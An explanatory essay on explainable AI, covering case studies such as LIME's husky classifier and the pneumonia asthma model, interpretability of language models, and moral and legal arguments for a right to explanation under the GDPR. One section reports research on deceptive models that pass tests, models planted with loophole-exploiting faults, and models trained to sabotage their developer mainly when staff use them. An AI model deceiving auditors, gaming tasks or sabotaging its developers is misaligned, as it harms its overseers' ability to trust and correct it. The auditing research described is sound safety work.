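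These results support the second step well, but D'Amour and colleagues propose more testing as the remedy. They recommend stress tests, which check a model's behaviour on specially chosen inputs, such as pictures from a new camera. One type changes part of an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. An engineer who changes an applicant's branch, keeps the postcode the same and runs the system again is doing this kind of stress test, and the result also gives her a counterfactual explanation. Explanation and behavioural testing therefore overlap. To add something beyond testing, explanations would have to help people find faults that nobody had thought to test for.

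### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known demonstration comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016). Their paper, *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that explains a single output with a simple surrogate model. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like.

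Ribeiro and his colleagues then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

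No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look or from hearing the questions again. The ten photographs also included the two mistakes that reveal the fault, and 12 students had mentioned the snow before they saw any explanation. The study is therefore better evidence that explanations can help people confirm a suspicion they already have than that explanations can lead them to a new one.

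Another experiment in the paper is closer to a problem that a developer might face. Ribeiro and his colleagues trained two classifiers to sort texts into Christian and atheist ones. They trained the first on posts from online newsgroups, which contained features such as author names that helped to identify the newsgroup but had nothing to do with religion. They trained the second on the same posts after removing many features that would not carry over to other texts.

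| Training data | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on religious and atheist websites |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The classifier with the better newsgroup score was the worse one for websites. People recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, were good at picking the better classifier after comparing explanations of a few outputs from each. Others improved the worse classifier by marking words in its explanations for deletion, over three rounds that took just under 11 minutes in total, which is direct evidence that explanations can help people make repairs. Testing both classifiers on websites would also have shown which was better, but only because the researchers had collected websites for the test, while the explanations helped people who had never seen that collection.

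### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large American healthcare project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method based on a weighted sum. The score is the probability that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

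A separate model, made of readable rules, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The data showed this pattern because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent these patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

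The researchers knew several ways to correct the neural networks' treatment of asthma, such as retraining them without that information. They decided against using the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received especially intensive care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead, in which anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

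The asthma fault was harder to catch by testing than the husky classifier's reliance on snow. The classifier could have identified wolves in its training photographs by their appearance or by the snow behind them, and one picture of a wolf on grass was enough to show which it had learned to use. The link between asthma and survival held throughout the hospital records, so using it would have improved a model's score on any test drawn from them. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure structural, and cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Observing the harm from the asthma rule directly would have required sending asthmatic patients home, and Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical.

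In such cases, examining what a model relies on can reveal an error that tests against recorded outcomes would miss. A behavioural test could have shown that changing the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" lowered the predicted risk, but a person with medical knowledge would still have had to recognise that this was dangerous.

Caruana and his colleagues returned to the problem with an interpretable model and the records of 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died. The model adds up a separate contribution from each of 46 pieces of information, such as age or heart rate, and from a few pairs of them:

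g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here y records whether the patient died, g is a fixed function that rescales the probability, and β₀ is a constant. A doctor can inspect each f as a graph. The model scored 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, an opaque combination of many decision trees. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the readable model lost little or no accuracy compared with them.

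It also showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and a doctor could correct this by redrawing one graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, and Caruana and his colleagues suspected the same cause. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, the team in the 1990s had not known about the patterns for chest pain or heart disease, because the rule-based model had no rules about them. He believes that the neural network had learned these patterns too. Reading the rule-based model had therefore exposed one fault that the neural network probably shared, but not the others.

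The graph for asthma doesn't show why the pattern exists. To choose the right correction, the researchers needed to know that hospitals had sent these patients to intensive care. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish explanations of how a model uses its inputs from explanations of how its training data made it that way. The second kind may suggest where else the model will make the same mistake. Sheh and Monteath add that anyone correcting faults must know whether an explanation comes from the decision process itself, because a post hoc explanation may have little to do with the fault. Redrawing the asthma graph is certain to change the predictions because the graph is part of the model. But an engineer who acts on a post hoc explanation has to run the system again to find out whether the repair worked.

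### When nobody suspects the fault

The students in the husky study saw a picture of a husky in snow, but an engineer checking a real system may not have such a revealing picture or know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation by planting faults. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some of the training sets, they gave every image in one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they added a tag to all the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

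To check whether a network relied on such a mark, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes, and counted how often the answer switched to the marked class. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every mark. They then applied three kinds of explanation methods, which were feature attribution, concept methods and influence methods. Concept methods measure how much the output depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes. Influence methods rank the training examples by their effect on the output.

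When the researchers knew about a tag and looked at images that contained it, the attribution methods picked it out fairly well. Attribution and concept methods both did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. If the images did not contain the mark, none of the three kinds of method clearly showed that anything was wrong.

The attribution methods also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it, so an engineer could not have concluded from a highlighted tag that the network was using it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each explanation with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays, the four methods averaged between 0.65 and 0.81 on the faulty network and between 0.46 and 0.61 on the one that ignored the tag. For dogs, the two ranges were similar, at 0.71 to 0.88 on the faulty network and 0.73 to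 0.81 on the other.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible faults of this kind. The table gives the median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
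|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept method | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no method worked for people who had not been warned, because none led them to reject the faulty model. This is a strict standard, since attribution and the concept method made people more hesitant about the faulty model but not about the sound one, which might be enough to prompt further checks. Among people who saw only predictions, the warning did not change the median response, so suspicion alone was not enough for them to detect the fault. People rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and the concept method, and the concept method works only if somebody has already thought of the concept to test.

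*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes a way to compare how well explanation methods detect unknown faults, and its subtitle suggests that some "may be effective". But a method that produces the relevant information still has to present it so that people notice it, and the 200 participants mostly didn't notice enough to reject a bad model.

These findings weaken the fourth step of the argument more for post hoc methods than for interpretable models. The asthma rule surprised the researchers, but they could find it because their model was readable and they could see every rule, including those they had no reason to question. Caruana's later model has 56 graphs, which a doctor can go through one by one. An engineer using post hoc methods on an image network sees explanations only for the images she chooses, and she may not choose any that reveal the fault.

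### Looking inside language models

Nobody can inspect a large language model graph by graph. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that people urgently need other ways to see inside such models. He gives two reasons why watching their behaviour isn't enough. Developers can only discover by trial which prompts will trick a model into giving dangerous information, and the number of possible tricks is huge. Training might also produce a model that deceives people. Amodei compares testing for deceit to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, because a deceptive model's good behaviour in tests would prove little.

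The underspecified retinal models diverged because the new camera was different, and a developer could deal with that by testing more cameras. But a deceptive model might behave well in every case that looked like a test, so more tests would only produce more reassuring results.

Amodei's proposed solution is to identify what the numbers inside a model represent. Most single units are hard to interpret because each responds to a mix of concepts. A technique called a sparse autoencoder finds combinations of units that each match a single concept, such as hesitation or music that expresses discontent. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million of these combinations in one medium-sized model, though Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more. When the researchers amplified the combination for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated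 conversations. This meets Woodward's test for a causal explanation, because changing the supposed cause changed the effect.

Researchers have also traced some of the steps by which one concept leads to another. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates "Dallas", then "Texas", then "Austin". Amodei hopes such methods will develop into something like an MRI scan for models, which would probably reveal many kinds of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He expected this to take five to ten years, although Anthropic's goal is to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He thought it was too early to mandate such scans by law, because it wasn't clear what companies should be required to do.

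Amodei supports the practical case with an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some made productive use of tools for looking inside the model. The experiment is closer to real auditing than the husky study is, because nobody had described the fault to the teams. But the teams that found the tools useful might have found the fault without them, so Amodei's summary doesn't show how much the tools added to ordinary testing.

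### Comparing explanations with behavioural tests

Experiments of this kind are called auditing games. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* credits a 2025 paper by Marks and colleagues with the idea of using them to check audits. It points out that people can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time, which makes fair comparisons hard. Auditors also differ in skill, so a team with better tools may win because of its people, not its tools. One solution is to assign many auditors at random. Another is to use AI systems as auditors, since they can replay the same game with no memory of the answer.

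A fair comparison would let both groups run the model on any input they liked, and give explanations to only one group. Neither the husky study nor Adebayo's did this. The people without explanations only saw predictions, and could not crop the snow out of a picture or paste a tag onto one to see whether the prediction changed. Both groups should also have the same amount of time, because an auditor who spends an hour reading explanations could have spent it running tests. Some of the models should be sound, so the researchers can count false alarms as well as correctly identified flaws.

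The choice of faults matters too. A pasted tag is easy to see once someone points it out, unlike a blurred background or a misleading pattern in hospital records. For Amodei's argument, the important faults are those that a model conceals. In 2026, Anthropic set up a blind auditing game with three models it had trained to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or making unwanted changes that break code. The models generally did this only when the company's own staff were using them, so tests that imitated other users could have missed it. But Anthropic had not trained them to hide the sabotage or evade the auditors. A game with models that did hide it would better test whether looking inside a model reveals what its behaviour does not. Researchers should also correct each model as the auditors advise and then try it on new cases, since a correct diagnosis may not lead to a repair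 that works.

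## The moral case: reasons owed to people affected by decisions

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model that scored teachers and helped the city decide whom to fire, to improve its schools. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, treats this as a moral question. Even if tests proved that a system never made a mistake, and engineers had little further use for explanations, the people it affected might still have a claim to them. Jongepier and Keymolen write in *Explanation and agency* that researchers have paid much less attention to why people should have such a claim than to what explanations are and how to build them.

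### Informed self-advocacy

The philosopher Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on an interest in informed self-advocacy, her term for a set of abilities that let people tell decision-makers what they need and value, and pursue it within an institution. People use these abilities when they have a say in the rules (representation), plan their conduct to meet those rules (agency), and get mistakes or unfair treatment put right (accountability). Agency depends partly on accountability. For example, saving for years to qualify for a loan makes little sense if the lender can refuse it by mistake and nobody will correct the error.

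Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh thinks of rights as limits on what powerful people and institutions may do at their own discretion. Her argument runs as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within institutions that are hierarchical and that they can't reasonably avoid.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
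4. A duty to explain doesn't cost so much that anyone could reasonably reject it.
5. People subject to such institutions therefore have a right to explanation.

Vredenburgh argues that people's interest in informed self-advocacy is weighty because of how hierarchies work. People at the top make rules and impose sanctions, so they can abuse their power, and even well-meaning managers may not know what the people below them need. Those people would have less to complain about if they could easily leave, but nobody can opt out of the criminal courts, and few people can do without a job or credit. She argues that fairness and legitimacy in such institutions both require informed self-advocacy. A state may punish someone only if he had the chance to obey the law, and a competition for jobs is fair only if the candidates are about equally able to find out how to qualify. She means her argument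 to cover opaque software and also opaque bureaucracies, such as the one in Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, where officials arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without ever telling him the charge.

The claim that people need explanations, not just evidence that something went wrong, is harder to defend. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. All the applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the federal employment commission that the tests were discriminatory. Behm never got an explanation, but his score was enough evidence to start a complaint.

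Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father and wouldn't have seen what the evidence meant. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it may be a poor one. She needs the employer's reason before she can dispute it. Evidence alone is often too little, but Behm's case also suggests that an expert can do a lot with very little information. Vredenburgh therefore includes free experts and advocates in the right to explanation. When Indiana automated welfare decisions in a pilot programme, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to ring who could tell them which form or signature was missing.

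Experts also help make explanations affordable. Vredenburgh holds that an explanation must be true, because someone who changes her behaviour in response to a false one will get no closer to her goal. It must also be intelligible. But a simple account of a complex system may leave out something important, and few institutions could afford to tailor a detailed one to each person. She therefore asks only for a general description of the rules, with experts to help people apply it. Her example is an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each claimant's yearly income evenly over the year. It sent many mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work, who had earned almost nothing in the weeks when they claimed. Once campaigners publicised the general method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing how the system had handled their own file.

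The table applies her account to the loan example.

| Ability | What the applicant could do | Explanation she would need |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Argue that the lender should change its rule | The rule and the main reasons for it |
| Agency | Arrange her finances so that she qualifies | The rule, and what generally enables people to meet it |
| Accountability | Get a mistaken or unfair refusal reversed | The rule, and why it was right to apply it to her |

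How much the lender must explain depends on the stakes. Vredenburgh would require no explanation for trivial decisions. Where an institution imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, she would forbid opaque procedures that leave them no chance to learn how to comply. Vaguer explanations may be enough when people compete for a benefit, as long as the competitors are equally well informed. The duty also weakens if the government makes banks use several different scoring models, because each set of criteria then matters less.

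### Understanding, contesting and changing a decision

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, which are more specific to the individual. These explanations are meant to help a person understand a decision, give her grounds for contesting it, and show her what to change to get a different result next time.

Two counterfactuals are true of the refused applicant, and they serve different aims. "With an income of 50 you would have got the loan" helps her to change the result, while "At another address you would have got the loan" gives her something to contest. She could also act on the second by moving, but that wouldn't make her more likely to repay. Vredenburgh wants to avoid this kind of gaming, so the causal explanations she recommends describe what generally leads to the outcome a decision-maker cares about, such as repayment,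 rather than how a system handled one file. But an applicant who is already a reliable borrower and whose only problem is her address needs a fact about the lender's system, because general advice on becoming reliable would be useless to her.

Contesting a decision can also take more than a counterfactual. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, points out that a decision may be mistaken because of wrong data, missing information or bad reasoning. The applicant can find a wrong income in her file, but she can't challenge the reasoning unless she knows what it was. A counterfactual would show that the postcode mattered without explaining why the lender thinks it should.

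A further difficulty is that fairness depends on how the lender treats other people. Taylor (2023) notes in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that it is unfair to require a higher salary from one applicant than from another for the same credit decision, and that nobody can detect this from a single case. Taylor also observes that an explanation can support someone's autonomy even if she can't change the result. A person who learns that her insurer turned her down over a pre-existing condition can look for another insurer or vote for changes to the healthcare system.

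### The argument from public reason

Vredenburgh starts from what people need in order to look after their own interests. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure starts from what an institution must do to exercise power legitimately. He draws on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires those who hold power to justify its use by reasons that citizens with different religions and moral outlooks could accept. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, sets out Maclure's argument before criticising it. It can be put in four steps:

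1. A decision that affects people's vital interests is legitimate only if the reasons for it are public and compatible with a shared conception of justice, so that others can examine them.
2. Human reasoning is often opaque, but institutions such as courts and administrative review make up for this by drawing out reasons and testing them.
3. No comparable institutions make up for the opacity of AI, because researchers can't translate a piece of code into a justification in ordinary language.
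4. The law should therefore oblige organisations to show that they can explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities.

In the second step, Maclure answers the common objection that it is unfair to demand explanations from machines when nobody can see into a judge's mind either. He replies that we don't rely on the judge's mind alone, because she works within a system of hearings, written reasons and appeals. His argument also covers people whom Vredenburgh's covers less easily. An applicant who has given up on banks and would never appeal has little use for an explanation, but on Maclure's view the lender still needs to have one.

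Da Silva agrees that we should look at institutions but argues that they support the opposite conclusion. Before a hospital uses a new medical tool, it has usually gone through clinical trials, ethics boards, a safety review and sometimes an assessment of its costs and benefits. Doctors then use it under professional guidelines. These checks give the public reasons for allowing the tool even if nobody knows how it works, and societies already accept reasons of this kind for drugs such as lithium. Da Silva thinks existing reviews are often too lax, but he proposes making them stricter for every medical product.

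Da Silva argues that Maclure must choose between two accounts of what public reason requires. If it requires knowledge of how a system reaches its outputs, it requires something that medicine never has, but if it requires only reasons for permitting the system, an opaque system can meet the standard. Da Silva adds that an organisation could use AI that it can't explain and still satisfy a widely used framework for rationing healthcare, which requires public decisions, relevant reasons that those affected can be expected to accept, and opportunities to appeal.

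The reply works better for medicine than for loans. A patient and her doctor usually want the same thing, so good evidence that a tool improves health gives the patient a reason to accept its use. A loan applicant and her lender want different things. A regulator's approval might give her a reason to accept that lenders use such systems, but it wouldn't give her a reason why the lender refused her. She could appeal, as the rationing framework requires, but she would have to guess what to argue. Da Silva defends opaque systems most firmly where the risk is low, so his argument is compatible with a stricter standard when an institution refuses someone something important.

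### Outcomes and procedures

Vredenburgh and Maclure would object to an unexplained refusal even if it were correct. Buijsman calls their arguments procedural and contrasts them with outcome-based arguments, on which a procedure is just if it gives the right result often enough. Suppose two lenders make identical decisions about identical applicants, but only one explains its decisions. On an outcome-based view, the lender that gives no explanations has done nothing worse than the other, unless explanations would have improved its later decisions. On a procedural view, it has wronged its applicants by giving them no means to influence decisions about their own lives.

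Several other writers make procedural arguments. Buijsman cites Seth Lazar, who argues that AI systems create and intensify relations of power, and that these relations need democratic legitimacy even when they serve the common good. Legal scholars have made similar points about giving reasons. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren write in *Lost in Translation* that giving reasons supports due process and acknowledges the agency of the person whom a decision affects. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) connect people's rights to explanation in court with their ability to contest judges' AI-assisted decisions.

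Buijsman argues that even an accurate system can lead to poor outcomes, because a person normally makes the final decision and can use the system badly. He is responding to opponents of explainability requirements, who usually appeal to outcomes and argue that a reliable enough system needs no explanation. In one experiment he cites, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They scored 53.9%, compared with 55.5% for people working without it, because they kept their original answer in 72% of the cases where the system disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse and put in less effort than those with a 75% accurate one.

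Buijsman concedes that the usual explanation methods have done little to improve results like these. He thinks better explanations would help, and a few studies support him. His outcome-based argument is therefore a good reason to distrust accuracy figures, but a weaker reason to expect explanations to solve the problem.

He concludes that the final decision must be explainable, but that the AI system need not be. Organisations should avoid arrangements in which a system in effect makes the decision and a person only checks it. He gives three examples of acceptable roles:

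- A system for suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. Doctors then make a diagnosis that they can explain from the test results.
- In breast-cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examine the images independently, and a patient goes for further tests if either flags a possible cancer.
- A health insurer's system pays high-scoring claims automatically. An employee decides the rest without help from AI and can explain any rejection.

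The lender could copy the insurer by letting a system approve easy cases and having a loan officer decide the others. This would give each refused applicant a person to argue with, but part of the process would still be opaque. If the system automatically approved most people outside P and sent most people in P to the loan officer, only the second group would run much risk of refusal. The officer could explain to an applicant why he had refused her, but not why the system had sent him her application and not her colleague's.

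### Causes, reasons and justifications

Suppose the lender replaces its rule with a neural network and uses feature attribution to explain its refusals. The applicant learns that her postcode contributed more to the result than her income did. This may look like the network's reason for refusing her, the way a dislike of people from P might be a loan officer's reason.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that explainable AI does not give reasons of the kind people act on, on either of the two main philosophical accounts of such reasons. On one account, a motivating reason is a causal or dispositional state of the person who acts. But someone who acts for a reason also takes it to count in favour of what she does, and it is unclear how a network's internal states could amount to that attitude. On the other account, giving someone's reason means showing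 her decision in a favourable light from her own point of view. Whoever gives it must be able to answer further questions about why she thought it a good reason, and she must have beliefs and concerns that we can recognise. Graff finds that opaque models and the methods for explaining them don't meet these conditions. He recommends treating their explanations as causal, because users who take them for reasons may expect too much of the system and rely on it too heavily.

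Taylor also thinks that people who ask for a decision's reasons are treating its source as a rational being like themselves. Stephen Downes, commenting on her article, remarked that humans don't work like that either. Even if he is right, an applicant can question a loan officer further and hold him to his answers. And a lender that uses a network still employs people who chose the data, the target and the cut-off. The applicant can ask for their reasons, whether or not the network has any.

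Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, propose that people stop looking for motivating reasons and ask for normative ones. A system is justifiable, on their account, if people can give an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes benefits and harms. They compare this with an appeal court, which examines the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion and doesn't try to discover what actually moved her. In their view, people should do this moral reasoning themselves, and it can consider consequences as well as fixed principles, such as never counting a patient's religion against him.

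They describe an algorithm for allocating organs that is simple, transparent and fair, except that it lowers a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car. Everyone can understand this algorithm perfectly, and understanding it shows them that they shouldn't trust it.

The loan rule could have the same defect. Suppose that an officer who disliked people from P wrote the postcode condition, and that people there repay as reliably as anyone else on the same income. "The system refused you because you earn 40 and live in P" is still true. The applicant learns from it what the refusal depended on, and she could use it to predict that her colleague across the river will get the loan. But nothing counts in favour of the condition, so the lender can't give her an acceptable reason for the refusal, even though the causal explanation is correct. A more faithful explanation method wouldn't help,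 because the fault is in the rule. If people in P did default more often, the lender could offer that as a normative reason, and she could answer that it is unfair to hold her neighbours' debts against her.

Babic and colleagues conclude that people affected by decisions need a right to justification rather than a right to explanation. Such a right would force decision-makers to state a criterion that others can challenge, prompt society to reflect, and show respect for people who lose out. They see no point in justifying each prediction of an automated trading system, and for many decisions they would provide a justification only on request. They also warn that justifications can serve merely to placate people.

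But the contrast between justification and explanation is too sharp, because people often can't judge a justification without knowing some causes. Babic and colleagues imagine a flu outbreak in which a policy of treating the sickest patients first leads doctors to refuse Black patients four times as often as White ones. This might be acceptable if the White patients really are sicker, but not if doctors are missing illness in the Black patients, so anyone judging the policy has to find out which is true. They also admit that an appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. The lender might justify its refusal by writing that the repayments would take up too much of the applicant's income. That might be a good reason, but a rule based on it would also have refused her colleague on the same salary. To discover that the lender is justifying a rule it doesn't use, the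 applicant has to know something about what the system's decisions depend on.

### Is there a general right to explanation?

Taylor stresses that a case for giving people explanations establishes a right to them only if it is strong enough to justify the burden on those who have to provide them. She argues that many of the motives for wanting explanations call for information, including reasons, that may be impossible to extract from an opaque system. She recommends pursuing the same goods by evaluating the system's outcomes. This could work well for fairness, because an auditor can compare refusal rates in P and elsewhere without explaining any single refusal. It seems less suitable for autonomy, because the applicant can't learn what to do next from a table of refusal rates.

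Other philosophers reject the right more directly. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) accept that explanations can sometimes serve important moral functions, but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Cordasco and colleagues focus on self-advocacy, arguing that explanations can serve this interest only if they track the truth and others can check them independently. They argue that when nobody can set the criteria for a decision in advance, meeting both demands makes decisions less accurate, so a general duty to explain would lead to worse decisions. They conclude that self-advocacy can't support such a duty by itself, although legality, fairness and trust sometimes can. The objection has little force for the lender's original rule, which has two conditions that anyone could publish, but more for a network that searches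 thousands of records for unexpected signs of default.

Vredenburgh's position is more moderate than the phrase "right to explanation" suggests, since she exempts low-stakes decisions and accepts that explanations are sometimes too burdensome to provide. She and her critics agree that some people should get explanations and others need not. Their main disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. If there is a right, a lender has to justify withholding an explanation; otherwise, the applicant has to show why her case is special.

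Vredenburgh thinks that letting people appeal and compensating them for mistakes can't replace explanation, because people who don't know why they lost can't tell whether to appeal. An explanation is equally useless to someone who can't overturn the decision. But a lender could have a second person review every refusal, so that applicants wouldn't have to decide whether to appeal. Regulators can also look for suspicious patterns and demand a justification when they find one, which is how American discrimination law often works. Vredenburgh cites this approach with approval, since it is hard to prove unfairness from a single case.

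Automatic review and monitoring could provide much of the accountability, but they would do less for people whom the lender has correctly refused under a defensible rule. These people have no grounds for appeal, but they may still want to know how to qualify next year. Sometimes it is better to make the decision matter less. Vredenburgh remarks that when there are very few routes to something valuable, creating more routes may be better than advising people how to compete for the existing ones.

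### When explanations are only partly faithful

Most of these arguments assume that the lender can explain its decisions truthfully. Suppose instead that it uses a neural network, and that its post hoc explanations are right for nine in ten applicants, but nobody knows which applicants were given wrong ones.

A weaker form of the argument from agency still holds. People often act on advice that is usually right, and Vredenburgh allows explanations that are only approximately true of a complex process. One applicant in ten would waste her efforts, but that might be tolerable if the lender warned everyone of the risk and advised nothing drastic.

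Accountability suffers more, because the errors need not be random. The lender chooses the explanation method and could choose one that tends to leave out the postcode. Vredenburgh acknowledges the worry that simplified models let decision-makers give people an illusion of understanding. An applicant with a single letter couldn't detect the omission, though an advocate with hundreds of letters might notice that the lender refuses people in P on incomes it accepts elsewhere. The claim that explanations show respect is also harder to defend, since the unlucky applicant would be arguing against a reason that had nothing to do with her refusal.

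Arguments about the system as a whole are least affected. The lender can truthfully state what the system is for, what data it uses, how often it is wrong and why the lender thinks it is fair, without explaining any single output. This is enough for people to object to the system or propose a different one, and it satisfies the weaker of Da Silva's two readings of public reason. Buijsman, who has proposed such disclosure, accepts that it gives people little help in challenging individual decisions.

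Counterfactual explanations have an advantage here if the lender tests them on the network itself rather than on a surrogate model. If the network approves the applicant's file when her income is changed to 50, the counterfactual is true of that network, even if nobody understands why. It may no longer be true next year, after the lender has retrained the network on new data. To address this, the lender could promise to approve the loan if her income reaches 50 within twelve months and nothing else in her file gets worse. She could rely on that promise however the network worked, but she still wouldn't know whether her postcode had counted against her.

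## What the law requires

Depending on where she lives, the refused applicant may have a legal right to an explanation as well as a moral one. In the European Union, that right would come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Each law gives explanations only to certain people for certain purposes, and the details determine what a lender has to put in its letter.

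### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal effects on them or affect them about as seriously. One of the law's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

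Article 15(1)(h) entitles anyone subject to such a decision to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and an explanation of what the processing will mean for them. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide the same information without being asked.

None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation. Recital 71 lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have, but a recital isn't binding by itself. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in 2017. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it made a particular decision, and argued that the GDPR gave people a right only to the general explanation, which they called a "right to be informed".

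There is good textual evidence that the GDPR doesn't give people a right to an explanation of a specific decision. Article 22 lists three safeguards, and explanation isn't one of them. An earlier draft included it, and legislators seem to have left it out of the final text on purpose. Articles 13 and 14 use the same words as Article 15, but they apply when an organisation collects someone's data, before there is any decision to explain.

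Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps a person to use her rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that a general account of a system can be separated so neatly from an account of a particular decision. The loan example supports them, since an applicant who knows the lender's rule and her own file can work out why the system refused her. But the example suits their argument because the rule has only two conditions. If the system were a neural network, a general description short enough to read would usually not let her work out the reason.

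### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's highest court addressed the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman identified as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, so the result it explained to her didn't match the one used to refuse her the contract.

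CK won a final judgment in October 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce it because, in the city's view, the agency had told her enough. She challenged the city, and the Viennese court that heard her case appointed an expert. He thought she should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data were given the same value. He thought the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Viennese court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

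Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling under which the agency could owe her an explanation even though it had only supplied the assessment. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the judges held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. Without that ruling, the agency could have said that it made no decision, and the phone company could have said that it knew nothing about the formula.

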